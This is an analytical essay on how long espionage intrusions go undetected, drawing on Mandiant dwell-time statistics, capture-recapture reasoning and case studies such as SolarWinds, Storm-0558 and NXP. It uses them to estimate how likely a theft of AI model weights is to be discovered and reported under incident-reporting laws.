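Companies got better at finding intruders over these years, but the figures at the two ends of the series cover different kinds of attack. The edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends* that covers 2011 concentrated on criminal and economic espionage cases, and its list of the four major types of attack did not include ransomware. That edition also defines the period in two ways, ending at "Mandiant's involvement" in a heading and at detection in the caption under the number. If Mandiant used the first definition, the 416 days include some time after the victim knew about the intrusion.

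The reporting periods changed as well. The figure for 2020 covers October 2019 to September 2020, and the one for 2021 covers the following 15 months. These changes are too small to explain the long decline, but they are a reason not to read much into a difference of two or three days between neighbouring years.

Even the lowest median in the series, 10 days in 2023, leaves a thief enough time. Google Cloud (2024) called that figure a big win for defenders, but also noted that Mandiant's red teams, which simulate attacks, needed only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

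### How far ransomware pulled the median down

Because ransomware intrusions are short, a growing share of them lowers the overall median dwell time even if nobody gets better at catching spies. The effect was largest in 2020. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021) reports that ransomware rose from 14 to 25 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in a year, while the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. The median was 5 days for ransomware cases and 45 for all others, so without ransomware the fall from the year before would have looked much smaller.

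The regional figures for 2020 fit this explanation. In the Americas, where more than 27 per cent of cases involved ransomware, the median fell from 60 days to 17. In the Asia-Pacific region, the share of ransomware cases fell and the median rose from 54 days to 76. The gap between ransomware and other cases continued in 2021, at 5 days for ransomware and 36 for everything else, according to Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*.

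By 2025 ransomware explained much less of the low median dwell time. It made up 13 per cent of investigations, with a median of nine days. Among the remaining cases, victims learned of 40.5 per cent within a week and 59.2 per cent within 30 days, so the median without ransomware was still under a month. Other quick crimes also keep the median low, including thefts in which the attacker threatens to publish the data but doesn't encrypt the victim's files. An auditor who wants to know how long spies go undetected therefore has to look at espionage cases separately.

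### The 2025 cases by attacker and by who noticed

Mandiant publishes separate medians for several groups of its 2025 cases.

| Group of cases | Median dwell time (days) |
|---|---|
| All | 14 |
| Ransomware | 9 |
| Cyber espionage | 122 |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 |
| Victim detected the intrusion itself (52% of cases) | 9 |
| Outside organisation told the victim (34%) | 25 or 26 |
| Attacker told the victim (14%) | 7 |

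The median espionage case lasted 122 days, almost nine times as long as the typical case. Mandiant does not say how many espionage cases there were, but it classed 16 per cent of the 288 threat groups it encountered in 2025 as espionage groups, so the median probably rests on a few dozen intrusions. Several of the North Korean workers went unnoticed for more than a year. *Key findings from the 2026 Public Sector M-Trends report and beyond* (Tomlinson and Valerio, 2026) mentions state-sponsored spies who remained hidden for over five years.

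The detection shares include breaches revealed by ransom notes, which a spy would not send, so they need adjusting before anyone applies them to a weight theft. When the attacker stayed silent, companies found about 60 per cent of breaches themselves and outsiders found about 40 per cent. Those figures still combine criminals and spies, and Mandiant does not publish the split for espionage alone. The share of spies that companies catch on their own could be much lower.

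Companies that found the intruder themselves took nine days, against 25 when an outsider told them. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the company's own defences have already missed, because once a company finds an intruder, no outsider needs to report it. Outsiders notice some of these missed intrusions on day 25, some after two years, and others never, so a company whose own defences fail cannot count on being told by day 25.

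Most of the increase that Mandiant calls significant, from 11 days in 2024 to 25 days in 2025, is probably an artefact. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a 2024 median of 26 days for victims notified by outside organisations and five days for those notified by the attacker. The 11-day figure seems to combine the two groups. The chart for 2025 again shows 26 days for outside organisations, although the text next to it gives 25, so the median for this group hardly changed.

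### Why other datasets give 3 days or 183

Other publishers give very different figures for the same period. TechArena (2026) reported a median of three days, a figure from the security company Sophos. Sophos counts cases from its emergency investigators and from its managed detection service, whose customers pay Sophos to watch their systems continuously. Its sample includes many of these customers, who will find intruders sooner than companies that call for help after something has gone wrong.

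IBM's annual study of data breaches gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). A few very long cases can raise a mean considerably. IBM's study also draws on a survey of 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston Privacy, 2026), whereas Mandiant uses its own investigators' findings.

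Neither comparison helps much with model weights, because all three samples contain mostly ordinary crime and a company can enter any of them only after learning of an intrusion.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

Suppose intruders break into 100 companies, 60 of the companies find out, and the median dwell time among those 60 is 14 days. The published median would be 14 days whether there were 40 undetected intrusions, 400, or none, because it covers only detected intrusions.

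In the same example, including the 40 hidden intrusions would raise the median. We would have to rank them as longer than any of the 60 known ones, so the median for all 100 would be the 50th shortest known case, which is longer than about 83 per cent of the 60. In Mandiant's 2025 data, victims learned of 62 per cent of intrusions within 30 days and 88 per cent within six months. If the 60 known cases followed that pattern, the median for all 100 would be between one and six months. If companies missed more than half of all intrusions, we could not calculate a median, because the middle case would have no discovery date.

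Better detection can make the published figure look worse. Suppose that next year 60 companies again find new intruders as quickly as before, and investigators also uncover 20 of the 40 old intrusions, each two years old. The median of the 80 cases would rise from 14 days to more than a month. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025 largely to long-running espionage and North Korean workers, and the espionage share of the groups it encountered doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. Readers cannot tell from the median whether spies became more active or investigators caught more of those already inside.

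### Right truncation

Dwell-time figures can be too low even for intrusions that will eventually be found, because the slowest discoveries have not happened yet. Statisticians call this bias right truncation. Epidemiologists faced it in the 1980s, when they estimated the incubation period of AIDS from patients who had already fallen ill. The data left out recently infected people with long incubation periods, so the disease seemed to develop faster than it did.

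Suppose that a certain kind of spy has the same small chance of discovery on every day, so that discovery times follow an exponential distribution, and that the true median is 730 days. The share of spies found within t days is then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/730).

Suppose a researcher studies intrusions that all began exactly one year ago and counts only those already found. The share found is F(365) = 1 − 2^(−0.5), or about 29 per cent. The median dwell time in this group is the time by which half of that 29 per cent had been found, so F(t) = 0.146 and t is about 167 days. The researcher would report a typical dwell time of five and a half months, when the true median is two years and 71 per cent of the spies would still be inside.

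The next table repeats the calculation for other true medians.

| True median | Share found within a year | Median of the cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 92% | 89 days |
| 1 year | 50% | 151 days |
| 2 years | 29% | 167 days |
| 5 years | 13% | 176 days |
| 10 years | 7% | 179 days |

The median discovery time among cases found within a year never exceeds about 182 days, however slow discovery becomes. When spies are very hard to find, the few discoveries are spread evenly over the year, so the median falls near the middle. A reader who saw only the last column could not tell whether discovery typically takes two years or ten. The share of spies found within the year would show the difference, but calculating it requires knowing how many spies there were.

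Mandiant's method is less biased than this example. It selects cases by the year of the investigation and includes intrusions that began earlier, so some of its 2025 cases had lasted more than five years. If the number of new intrusions were the same every year and someone eventually found them all, each year's discoveries would contain the right proportion of long intrusions.

The bias returns when intrusions become more frequent, because recent ones outnumber old ones among the discoveries. If the number of new intrusions doubled every year and the true median was again 730 days, the cases discovered in any one year would have a median of about 243 days. This bias is probably strong for AI developers. States have had a reason to steal model weights for only a few years, so few thefts are old enough to have been discovered late.

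Assuming a constant daily chance of discovery also overstates the defender's odds of detecting a theft. An intruder who copies the weights and leaves stops producing new evidence, while the company deletes old logs on schedule. The daily chance of discovery therefore falls over time, and many thefts not noticed in the first months will never be noticed.

### Estimating the hidden cases from overlapping detectors

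There is a standard way to estimate a population that nobody can count directly. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many of those fish carry a mark. If the first catch contains n1 fish, the second n2, and m fish appear in both, the estimated population is

N = n1 × n2 / m.

The method, called capture-recapture, works because the marked share of the second catch (m / n2) estimates the share of the lake's fish that were in the first catch. Applied to intrusions, the two catches would be the cases companies find themselves and the cases outsiders find. Suppose companies find 60 intrusions, outsiders find 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is then N = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two lists contain 76 different intrusions, so about 24 remain hidden.

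We cannot do this calculation with Mandiant's published shares. The 52, 34 and 14 per cent group cases only by who noticed the intrusion first, so each case appears in one category and the overlap m is unknown. Biologists release the fish they catch and can catch them again, but a company that finds an intruder removes him, so nobody can learn whether an outsider would have found him a month later.

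Investigators could sometimes measure the overlap between the intrusions that victims find and those that outsiders find. When police seize a server that an intruder used to control backdoors, it may hold a list of victims, and investigators could ask each one whether it had already found the intruder. If 10 of 50 had, the victims' detection rate for this intruder would be about 20 per cent. A security firm could also check, each time an outsider reports an intrusion, whether the victim's own software had already raised an alarm. Regulators would learn more from published counts of this kind than from another decade of median dwell times.

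The formula also assumes that the two detectors work independently, so that an intrusion on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, careless intruders are easier for any detector to find than careful ones. Suppose there are 200 intrusions, 100 noisy and 100 quiet, and each detector finds 80 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. Each list then contains 90 cases, and on average 65 appear on both. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125 intrusions. The two lists together already contain 115, so an analyst would conclude that about 10 remain hidden, when the true number is 85.

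Positive correlation of this kind makes the estimate too low, because the overlap is larger than chance would produce. The estimate can be too high if the detectors watch different places, for example if a company's software covers laptops while an outside firm mainly sees attacks on edge devices. For state espionage, positive correlation seems more likely, since a skilled spy tries to avoid every kind of detector. An auditor should therefore treat such an estimate as a minimum. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but the calculation still leaves out intruders whom no detector could ever find.

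### Academic estimates

Researchers have had most success estimating how many attacks go undetected when the attacks leave public traces. In *Fishing for Phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture-recapture to two independent lists of phishing sites. They estimated that the lists covered about 40 per cent of the scams but about 80 per cent of the network blocks that hosted them. Phishing suits the method because a site has to be visible to its victims, so two organisations can observe the same one, whereas outsiders cannot see a backdoor inside a single company.

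Bilge and Dumitraş, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), searched records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded, looking for malicious files that exploited software flaws that had since become public. Attackers had exploited 18 of these flaws before the public knew of them, and for 11 of the 18 nobody had previously known about the early attacks. Such attacks lasted 312 days on average. The study shows that later knowledge can uncover intrusions that everyone missed at the time, if someone kept the records. But its figures also depend on detection, because the researchers could search only for flaws and files that security firms had identified by 2012.

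The closest model for estimating the share of intrusions that go undetected comes from research on accounting fraud. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), compared these companies with others and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. A similar study of intrusions would need an event that made a whole group of companies search thoroughly, whether or not they had seen any sign of trouble, and report what they found. Even then it would miss thefts whose evidence had already disappeared, so its estimate of the hidden share would be a minimum.

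## How long-hidden spying operations were found

Nobody can count the intrusions that remain hidden, but some operations were discovered after months or years, and investigators have worked out roughly when they began and what ended them. Two became public in 2026. Each of the older cases below resembles a theft of model weights in some way, for example because the thief copied a file and its owner never noticed.

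### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the incident-response firm Sygnia published its findings on intruders who had been inside a large organisation's internal network since at least 2016. Sygnia calls the case Operation Highland and attributes it to Velvet Ant, an espionage group that the firm links to China. Sygnia did not name the victim, but Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes it as a provider of critical national infrastructure.

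The intruders wanted to reach a part of the network that had no direct connection to the internet. According to *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026), they first took over machines that did have one, then used them to reach the isolated part and obtain sensitive data. They also replaced parts of the software that checks passwords at login. The replacements let them in whenever they liked and recorded the real administrators' passwords and commands.

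Chen Tiktin, who leads the Sygnia response team, told Muncaster that nobody could have distinguished the intruders' activity from legitimate administration. Software that searches for known malicious programs had nothing to find. Changing every password would not have helped either, because the altered software would have captured the new ones (The Hacker News, 2026).

The intruders could also stop the login software from recording their own sessions, so some of their activity was never logged. Investigators got the date 2016 from files the intruders left behind, in which an old version of the altered software had saved captured passwords and commands. Toulas (2026), in *Chinese hackers hijack auth flow, spy on isolated network for a decade*, gives 2016 as the start of the campaign, but that is only the date of the oldest surviving trace, so the break-in may have been earlier. If the intruders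 had deleted those files, Sygnia would probably have reported a shorter intrusion.

Reference works can lag behind such findings. MITRE ATT&CK's *Velvet Ant* (2025), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups, was updated on 31 July 2026, about seven weeks after the Highland findings appeared, but still described the group as operating "since at least 2021". A company that relied on the entry to decide how far back to search would have stopped five years too soon.

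Mitchell, Muncaster and Toulas do not say what first led the victim to investigate, or whether it told any authority. Without knowing the victim's country, an outsider cannot tell whether a law required the victim to report the intrusion.

The case is a warning to AI developers who plan to keep weights on isolated networks, because isolation made the intruders' work harder but did not keep them out. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps told Muncaster that such networks need disproportionately close monitoring, although their owners may be tempted to watch them less.

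### Bulgaria's government networks

On 12 August 2026 Bulgaria's innovation ministry announced that it had found unauthorised access to some administrative networks while introducing a national cybersecurity system. BTA's *Government Uncovers Apparent Years-Long Breach of Administrative Networks* (2026) reported that the activity might have gone on for years. The minister, Ivan Vassilev, disclosed the scale on 18 November, saying that intruders had downloaded more than 130 GB, or 62 million pages, since 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026). The documents covered almost every area of government, including cabinet work and correspondence between ministries.

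The intruders were inside the infrastructure that state institutions use to exchange information. In *Държавата прекъсна най-продължителната известна кибершпионска операция срещу българската администрация*, Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation attributes the long delay in finding them to defences that had never worked as a single system. A new system gave officials their first combined view of the state's networks, and the ministry thinks the operation would otherwise have stayed hidden indefinitely. The ministry has an interest in praising a system it had just introduced, but the timing supports its account, since five years passed without an alarm and the discovery came during the rollout.

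Stealing 130 GB over five years means moving about 70 MB a day, too little to stand out in a government's ordinary traffic. At that rate a single terabyte would take almost 40 years, so a thief who wanted the weights of a leading model would have to move data much faster, which would be easier to notice. The case is more like the theft of research notes, source code or a small model.

Officials still could not say who was responsible. Vassilev said they suspected several international hacking groups but had no conclusive evidence tying the groups to a foreign government. He said officials had so far found no evidence that the intruders had compromised Bulgarians' personal data. He probably meant data in registers of citizens, since 62 million pages of official papers must contain many names.

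The government brought in police, intelligence agencies and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and asked prosecutors to look into possible failures by state institutions during the years the intrusion went unnoticed. The EU's NIS2 directive covers central government bodies, but the 24-hour deadline for an early warning starts only when the affected body becomes aware of the incident, so the directive did not require a report while the intruders were undetected.

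Bulgaria noticed less stealthy attackers much sooner. Hackers stole the financial records of millions of people from its tax agency in late June 2019, and the theft came to light in mid-July because a person claiming to be a Russian hacker offered the data to local media, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers steal millions of Bulgarians financial records tax agency* (2019). In April 2025 a breach was detected at the country's delegation to NATO. The attackers wanted a ransom, according to BNR's *Bulgaria's Permanent Delegation to NATO was subject to cyberattack, MP says* (2025). By then the spies had been inside the administration's networks for about four years.

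### NXP's chip designs

The breach of the Dutch chipmaker NXP is the closest industrial parallel to the theft of a developer's model weights. Chip designs, like weights, are expensive files that stay in place when a thief copies them. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the hacking group Chimera, which researchers link to China, had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The group read employees' mailboxes and searched network drives that held chip designs.

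Chimera needed little special equipment. It logged in to employees' accounts with passwords that had leaked from other websites, came back every few weeks to look for new material, and used commercial cloud storage to send out what it found.

NXP learned of the intrusion after the same group, Chimera, broke into the airline Transavia, a subsidiary of KLM, in September 2019. Investigators at Transavia found that the intruders' systems had been communicating with addresses belonging to NXP. Chimera might have stayed at NXP for much longer if it hadn't broken into the airline.

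NXP disclosed the compromise of some of its systems in its 2019 annual report, filed early in 2020. In a passage on general business risks, the company wrote that it had become aware of the compromise in January 2020, did not believe the damage was material, and was still evaluating how much data the intruders had reached. The passage did not mention chip designs, China, or that the intruders had had access for more than two years. The public learned those details from a newspaper almost four years later.

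The SEC's incident rule did not yet exist, and it might not have changed much, because it too lets the company judge what is material. NXP argued that its designs were too complex for a thief to reproduce easily. An AI developer could not make the same argument, because a thief can run stolen weights on computers that are available to buy or rent.

The law treated the airline, Transavia, differently because it had lost passengers' personal data. European data protection law applied, and in 2021 the Dutch regulator publicly fined the company €400,000 for poor security. The same group had stolen from both companies, but data protection law led to a public record of the theft that probably mattered less to national security.

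### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading Microsoft customers' hosted email accounts. In a 2024 review, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected individual accounts, including the US commerce secretary's. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

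The intruders had obtained a signing key, a secret file that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a login is genuine. With it, they could forge logins without stealing any passwords.

The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. It paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included a log of each time a program or person opened an email, and its security staff had written their own alert based on that log. The alert went off on 15 June 2023, and the department called Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary login tokens from customers' computers. It then discovered that the tokens were forged, found the other victims and made the case public on 11 July. Many customers had a cheaper licence without that log and could not have found the intrusion this way. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to provide more logs at no extra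 cost.

Microsoft could not determine how or when the key had left its systems. In September 2023 it published a theory that a crashed program had copied the key into a diagnostic file, which an intruder then reached through an engineer's account. It acknowledged that it no longer had logs showing the theft. By November it had told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not publish a correction until March 2024. An auditor should therefore ask which records support a company's account of a theft, even when the account is detailed and public.

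The signing key resembles model weights in that copying it changed nothing at Microsoft. The theft was discovered only because the thieves used the key against Microsoft's own service, where a customer could see the effects. By contrast, a thief can run stolen weights on his own computers without ever contacting the developer again.

As a federal agency, the State Department already had to report incidents to CISA, but its call to Microsoft mattered more because only Microsoft could find the remaining victims.

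### SolarWinds

Intruders broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, in 2019 and hid a backdoor in an update to its Orion product. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update from March 2020 onward. The intruders selected the customers that interested them most for further spying, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among these.

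The operation ended because the intruders made a mistake at one victim, the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. An intruder using an employee's account registered a second phone for login checks. A colleague asked the employee about it, and he said the phone was not his. FireEye discovered that the intruders had stolen the tools it used to simulate attacks, announced the theft on 8 December 2020, and traced the break-in to the SolarWinds update. The backdoor became public on 13 December.

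Others had seen parts of the operation earlier. *Wired* reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It brought in outside investigators, who contacted SolarWinds, but nobody found the backdoor. That autumn Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attack that came from its own Orion server. The SEC later alleged that an unnamed security firm asked SolarWinds in October 2020 whether it had seen similar activity, and that an employee wrongly said no. A judge dismissed most of the SEC's case in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in 2025.

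SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in, though it narrowed the possibilities to three. The attackers had more than a year to clean up before the company investigated, and they had already removed their code from its build system.

After the announcement, thousands of customers searched their networks, whether or not they had noticed anything wrong. For this one backdoor, the search was roughly equivalent to the scrutiny that followed Arthur Andersen's collapse. Of the roughly 110 organisations the intruders singled out, only a handful are known to have noticed anything beforehand, and only FireEye traced the intrusion to its source. A victim therefore had about a 1 per cent chance of identifying the operation in the nine months after the first tampered updates. The chance of noticing something was higher, and the known cases could understate it, since some victims may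 have seen signs and kept quiet.

FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in February 2021 that people would probably still be unaware of the campaign if FireEye had not disclosed it. Congress passed CIRCIA the following year.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into telephone and internet companies. The public learned of it from press reports in autumn 2024. By December the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims and estimated that the intruders had been inside for one to two years. A later advisory by American and allied agencies dated related activity to 2021. The group copied the call records of a very large number of people, listened to the calls or read the messages of a small number, mostly in government or politics, and took information about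 wiretaps that American courts had ordered.

The carriers do not seem to have uncovered the campaign on their own. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said in January 2025 that her agency had earlier found the same intruders in federal networks, without knowing they were part of a larger operation. That discovery led law enforcement to servers the group had rented, and evidence from those servers led to the carriers.

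Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said that the intruders had erased logs, that many companies had not kept adequate ones, and that nobody would ever know the full extent of the intrusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun a review, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, so there is no public account comparable to the one for Storm-0558.

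Throughout this period, American carriers had to notify the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days of determining that someone had obtained customers' call records. The rule therefore required no reports during the years before they made such a determination.

### What exposed each operation

Two further cases that Sygnia investigated help to classify how these operations are discovered. In Weaver Ant, named after another China-linked group, Sygnia was removing a different intruder when a disabled account that Weaver Ant had used became active again. The activity came from a server that nobody had known was compromised. Sygnia then found that intruders had controlled an internal server for several years. In Fire Ant, Sygnia installed a monitoring tool on the victim's hypervisors. Israel Trade (2025) credits this tool with the discovery, but the article is promotional and has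 an obvious interest in doing so.

| Operation | Access began | Found | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2021 | August 2026 | New sensor: combined monitoring of all state networks |
| Fire Ant | Not published | By 2025 | New sensor: monitoring of hypervisors |
| Storm-0558 | Email from May 2023, key theft undated | June 2023 | For the State Department, extra logs and its own alert; for Microsoft, an outsider's tip |
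| NXP | Late 2017 | January 2020 | Another victim, Transavia |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or later | 2024 | Other victims, in the federal government |
| SolarWinds | 2019 | December 2020 | For FireEye, an intruder's slip; for SolarWinds, an outsider's tip |
| Weaver Ant | Several years earlier | By 2025 | An account reactivated during another investigation |
| Operation Highland | 2016 or earlier | Made public June 2026 | Not published |

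A new sensor is the only one of these causes that a developer can arrange for itself. It also makes a sudden discovery harder to interpret. A company that starts monitoring its hypervisors and reports an old intrusion a month later has probably become safer, even though a competitor that monitors nothing has a cleaner record.

The other causes of discovery depend on outsiders or luck. Investigators working for Transavia had to look beyond its network, and FireEye had to ask about one unfamiliar phone. Earlier investigators had examined the same SolarWinds software with some care and found nothing. Outside organisations made about a third of the discoveries in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but in several of these long operations, an outside organisation or another victim's misfortune was decisive.

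A company can also find an intruder by checking for changes. The Hacker News recommends comparing login programs with known good copies, since no alert will flag the altered ones. This check could have exposed Highland at any time after the first alteration.

### Whether a reporting duty would have ended them sooner

A duty to report a breach once it is discovered could not have helped most of these victims discover theirs sooner. Bulgaria's ministries, NXP and the telephone companies did not know they had been breached. Even a rule like HIPAA's, which also covers breaches that an organization should have known about, would have been hard to apply to telephone companies that kept poor logs.

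A report by one victim could more plausibly have helped another. In 2020, the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described how Chimera had attacked at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over the previous two years, so some of those attacks happened while the group was still inside NXP. If the Taiwanese victims had promptly reported them to an authority that warned chipmakers abroad, NXP could have searched for the same signs of intrusion perhaps a year earlier. That would have required the first victims to notice the attacks in time and the authorities in two countries to share what they knew.

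In the SolarWinds case, an agency that received both the Justice Department's observation in May 2020 and a security firm's in October could have seen that the two involved Orion. But the Justice Department told *Wired* that it had notified CISA at the time, and the operation continued for about six more months. Reports help only if somebody compares them and has the power to demand a closer look at the supplier. The brief, confidential reports that US state AI laws will produce may be hard to use in this way.

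Sharing worked best where the person who found the intrusion knew exactly whom to tell. The State Department's call led Microsoft to 21 other organisations, and FireEye's disclosure led to about a hundred victims. Publication can also help other organisations without exposing the victim. Within days of Sygnia's Highland findings, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, had passed them on in *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), although nobody had named the victim. The Swiss government's response team, GovCERT.ch, went further after spies broke into the defence company RUAG. Its public technical report, *APT Case RUAG* (2016), gives a chronology of the case and describes the malware and the intruders' methods, so other organisations could look for the same traces.

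An AI developer could release the same kind of detail without publishing anything about its models. Its direct competitors would gain the most, which is a reason to send the first warning through an authority.

### The operations that were found

All these operations were found, and the ways they were found are more likely to catch some kinds of spy than others. Chimera kept returning to NXP for more than two years. Storm-0558 used its stolen key on a system that its victims could observe. The Russian service used one backdoor against about a hundred organisations, and Salt Typhoon spread across an industry. Each of these actions gave defenders more chances to detect the spies.

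A campaign with many victims is much more likely to be found than one with few. If each victim independently has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the campaign, and whoever notices warns the rest, then a campaign with k victims has a 1 − 0.95^k chance of being found.

| Victims | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 22 | 68% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a spy who wants their weights has few targets and creates few opportunities for discovery. The chances of exposure are probably lower than the table shows, because a method that gets past one company's defences tends to get past another's, and a company that notices may not tell anyone.

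The known cases are also biased towards those that somebody chose to publish. NXP's became widely known because journalists pursued it, and Highland's victim is still anonymous. Companies that found spies, removed them and kept quiet are missing, although they knew enough to comply with a reporting law. The known cases also exclude any operation whose traces had disappeared before anyone installed a new sensor, and searching harder now cannot recover these.

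## How likely a hidden weight theft is to produce a report

Luck exposed several of the long-hidden spying operations, and an auditor can estimate how much luck it would take to expose a theft at a particular AI developer. A report requires every step of the reporting chain to succeed, so the chance of a report, r, is a product:

r = P(recorded) × P(kept) × P(noticed) × P(recognised) × P(reportable) × P(reported)

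Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance that one step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. P(noticed), for example, is the chance that somebody notices the theft when a record of it still exists.

Nobody has published these probabilities for any AI developer, so the values below are illustrative. They are for a weight theft by a skilled outsider from a developer with ordinary corporate logging.

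| Step | Illustrative value | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.7 | Spies settle on edge devices and hypervisors, which often cannot run EDR |
| Still kept when somebody looks | 0.5 | BRICKSTORM intrusions averaged 393 days, and a common retention period is 90 |
| Noticed | 0.4 | Some operations went unnoticed for years at well-defended victims |
| Recognised as weight theft | 0.7 | Microsoft never established how its signing key left |
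| Reportable | 1, or 0.05 with a harm condition | The wording of each law |
| Reported | 0.95 | Fines for silence, and past cases of concealment |

Without a harm condition, about 9 per cent of such thefts would lead to a report (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.093). The California, New York and Illinois laws have a harm condition, and a 5 per cent chance of meeting it lowers the figure to 0.47 per cent, or about one theft in 200. Even 5 per cent is probably too high, because the developer may never learn of the injury.

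Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal published in June, lists the unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it causes harm. In this example, dropping the harm condition would make a report 20 times as likely.

### Checking the inputs

The value of 0.5 for keeping records is the easiest to check, because a developer knows how long it keeps its logs. Mandiant calls 90 days a standard retention period. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with the espionage median of 122 days, 40 per cent of intrusions are discovered while logs from the first day still exist. With BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days, about 20 per cent are. Thieves usually reach the weights some time after they break in, and a large developer may keep logs for longer, so 0.5 is defensible for records of the theft itself. It could easily be too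 high, since both discovery times cover only intrusions that somebody found.

The chance that a theft is recorded depends partly on whose computers hold the weights. A LessWrong post, *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, argues that an earlier Anthropic security standard did not cover Amazon or Google employees as insiders, although both companies provide cloud services to Anthropic. If a cloud provider's employee copied the weights, any record would probably be in the provider's logs, and the developer might never see it.

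The 0.4 for noticing is the weakest guess in the table, and a developer could replace it with a measurement by hiring people to attempt a theft. The share of silent intrusions that victims discovered themselves in Mandiant's 2025 cases, 60 per cent, can't replace it because that figure leaves out every intrusion that nobody found.

A value of 0.95 for the last step assumes that almost every developer obeys the law. Uber did not in 2016, when it paid hackers $100,000 and concealed the theft of data on 57 million people. A jury later convicted its former security chief. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system a year earlier and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and executives believed he had no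 ties to a foreign government. No AI reporting law applied at the time. If developers reported only half of the thefts they recognised, the 9 per cent would fall to about 5.

The formula omits tips from outsiders. Police may seize the thief's server, or another victim may recognise the same intruder, and either can alert a developer that kept no records. If that happens in 5 per cent of thefts, independently of the developer's own defences, the chance of a report rises from 9 to about 14 per cent. Such tips exposed the intrusions at NXP and the American telephone companies, so 5 per cent may be too low for a group that attacks many victims, though it may be too high for a spy interested in only one or two AI developers.

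### Separate estimates for noisy and quiet thieves

An auditor should not use averages over all attackers as the probabilities in the chain. Suppose half of all thieves are noisy, with a 0.9 chance of failing to hide at each of three steps, and half are quiet, with a 0.3 chance. The average at each step is 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 22 per cent. In fact, 73 per cent of the noisy thieves and 3 per cent of the quiet ones fail at all three steps, which is 38 per cent of all thieves. Both the 22 and 38 per cent figures are far too high for a quiet thief such as a spy.

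Thefts for extortion are the easiest to notice. In Mandiant's ransomware cases for 2025, the attacker told the victim in 44 per cent of cases, victims found the intrusion themselves in 41 per cent, and outsiders told them in the remaining 15 per cent. A gang that demanded money for stolen weights would also have to prove that it had them, for example by sending a sample, so the developer would have little need for its own logs to recognise the theft. An 80 per cent chance of a report seems reasonable for such a theft under a law without a harm condition.

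### What a silent year proves

Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of a report should change an estimate of whether a developer's weights were stolen. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 10 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and 100 of them do. If 9 per cent of thefts lead to a report, 9 of those developers report a theft and 91 do not. The 900 that lost nothing also report nothing. Of the 991 developers without a report, 91 have lost their weights, so the absence of a report lowers an auditor's estimate only slightly, from 10 per cent to 9.2 per cent.

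If 80 per cent of thefts led to a report, only 20 robbed developers would be among 920 silent ones, and the estimate would fall to 2.2 per cent. In general, with a prior chance of theft p,

P(theft | silence) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

The next table uses the same formula to show which step matters most. It raises one or more of the illustrative values and keeps the prior at 10 per cent.

| Change to the example | Chance of a report | Chance of theft after a silent year |
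|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Reported: 0.95 to 1 | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Recorded: 0.7 to 0.95 | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Recognised: 0.7 to 0.95 | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Kept: 0.5 to 0.95 | 17.7% | 8.4% |
| Noticed: 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.1% | 8.0% |
| Kept and noticed: both to 0.95 | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| All five steps at 0.95 | 77.4% | 2.5% |
| All five at 0.95, with a harm condition | 3.9% | 9.7% |

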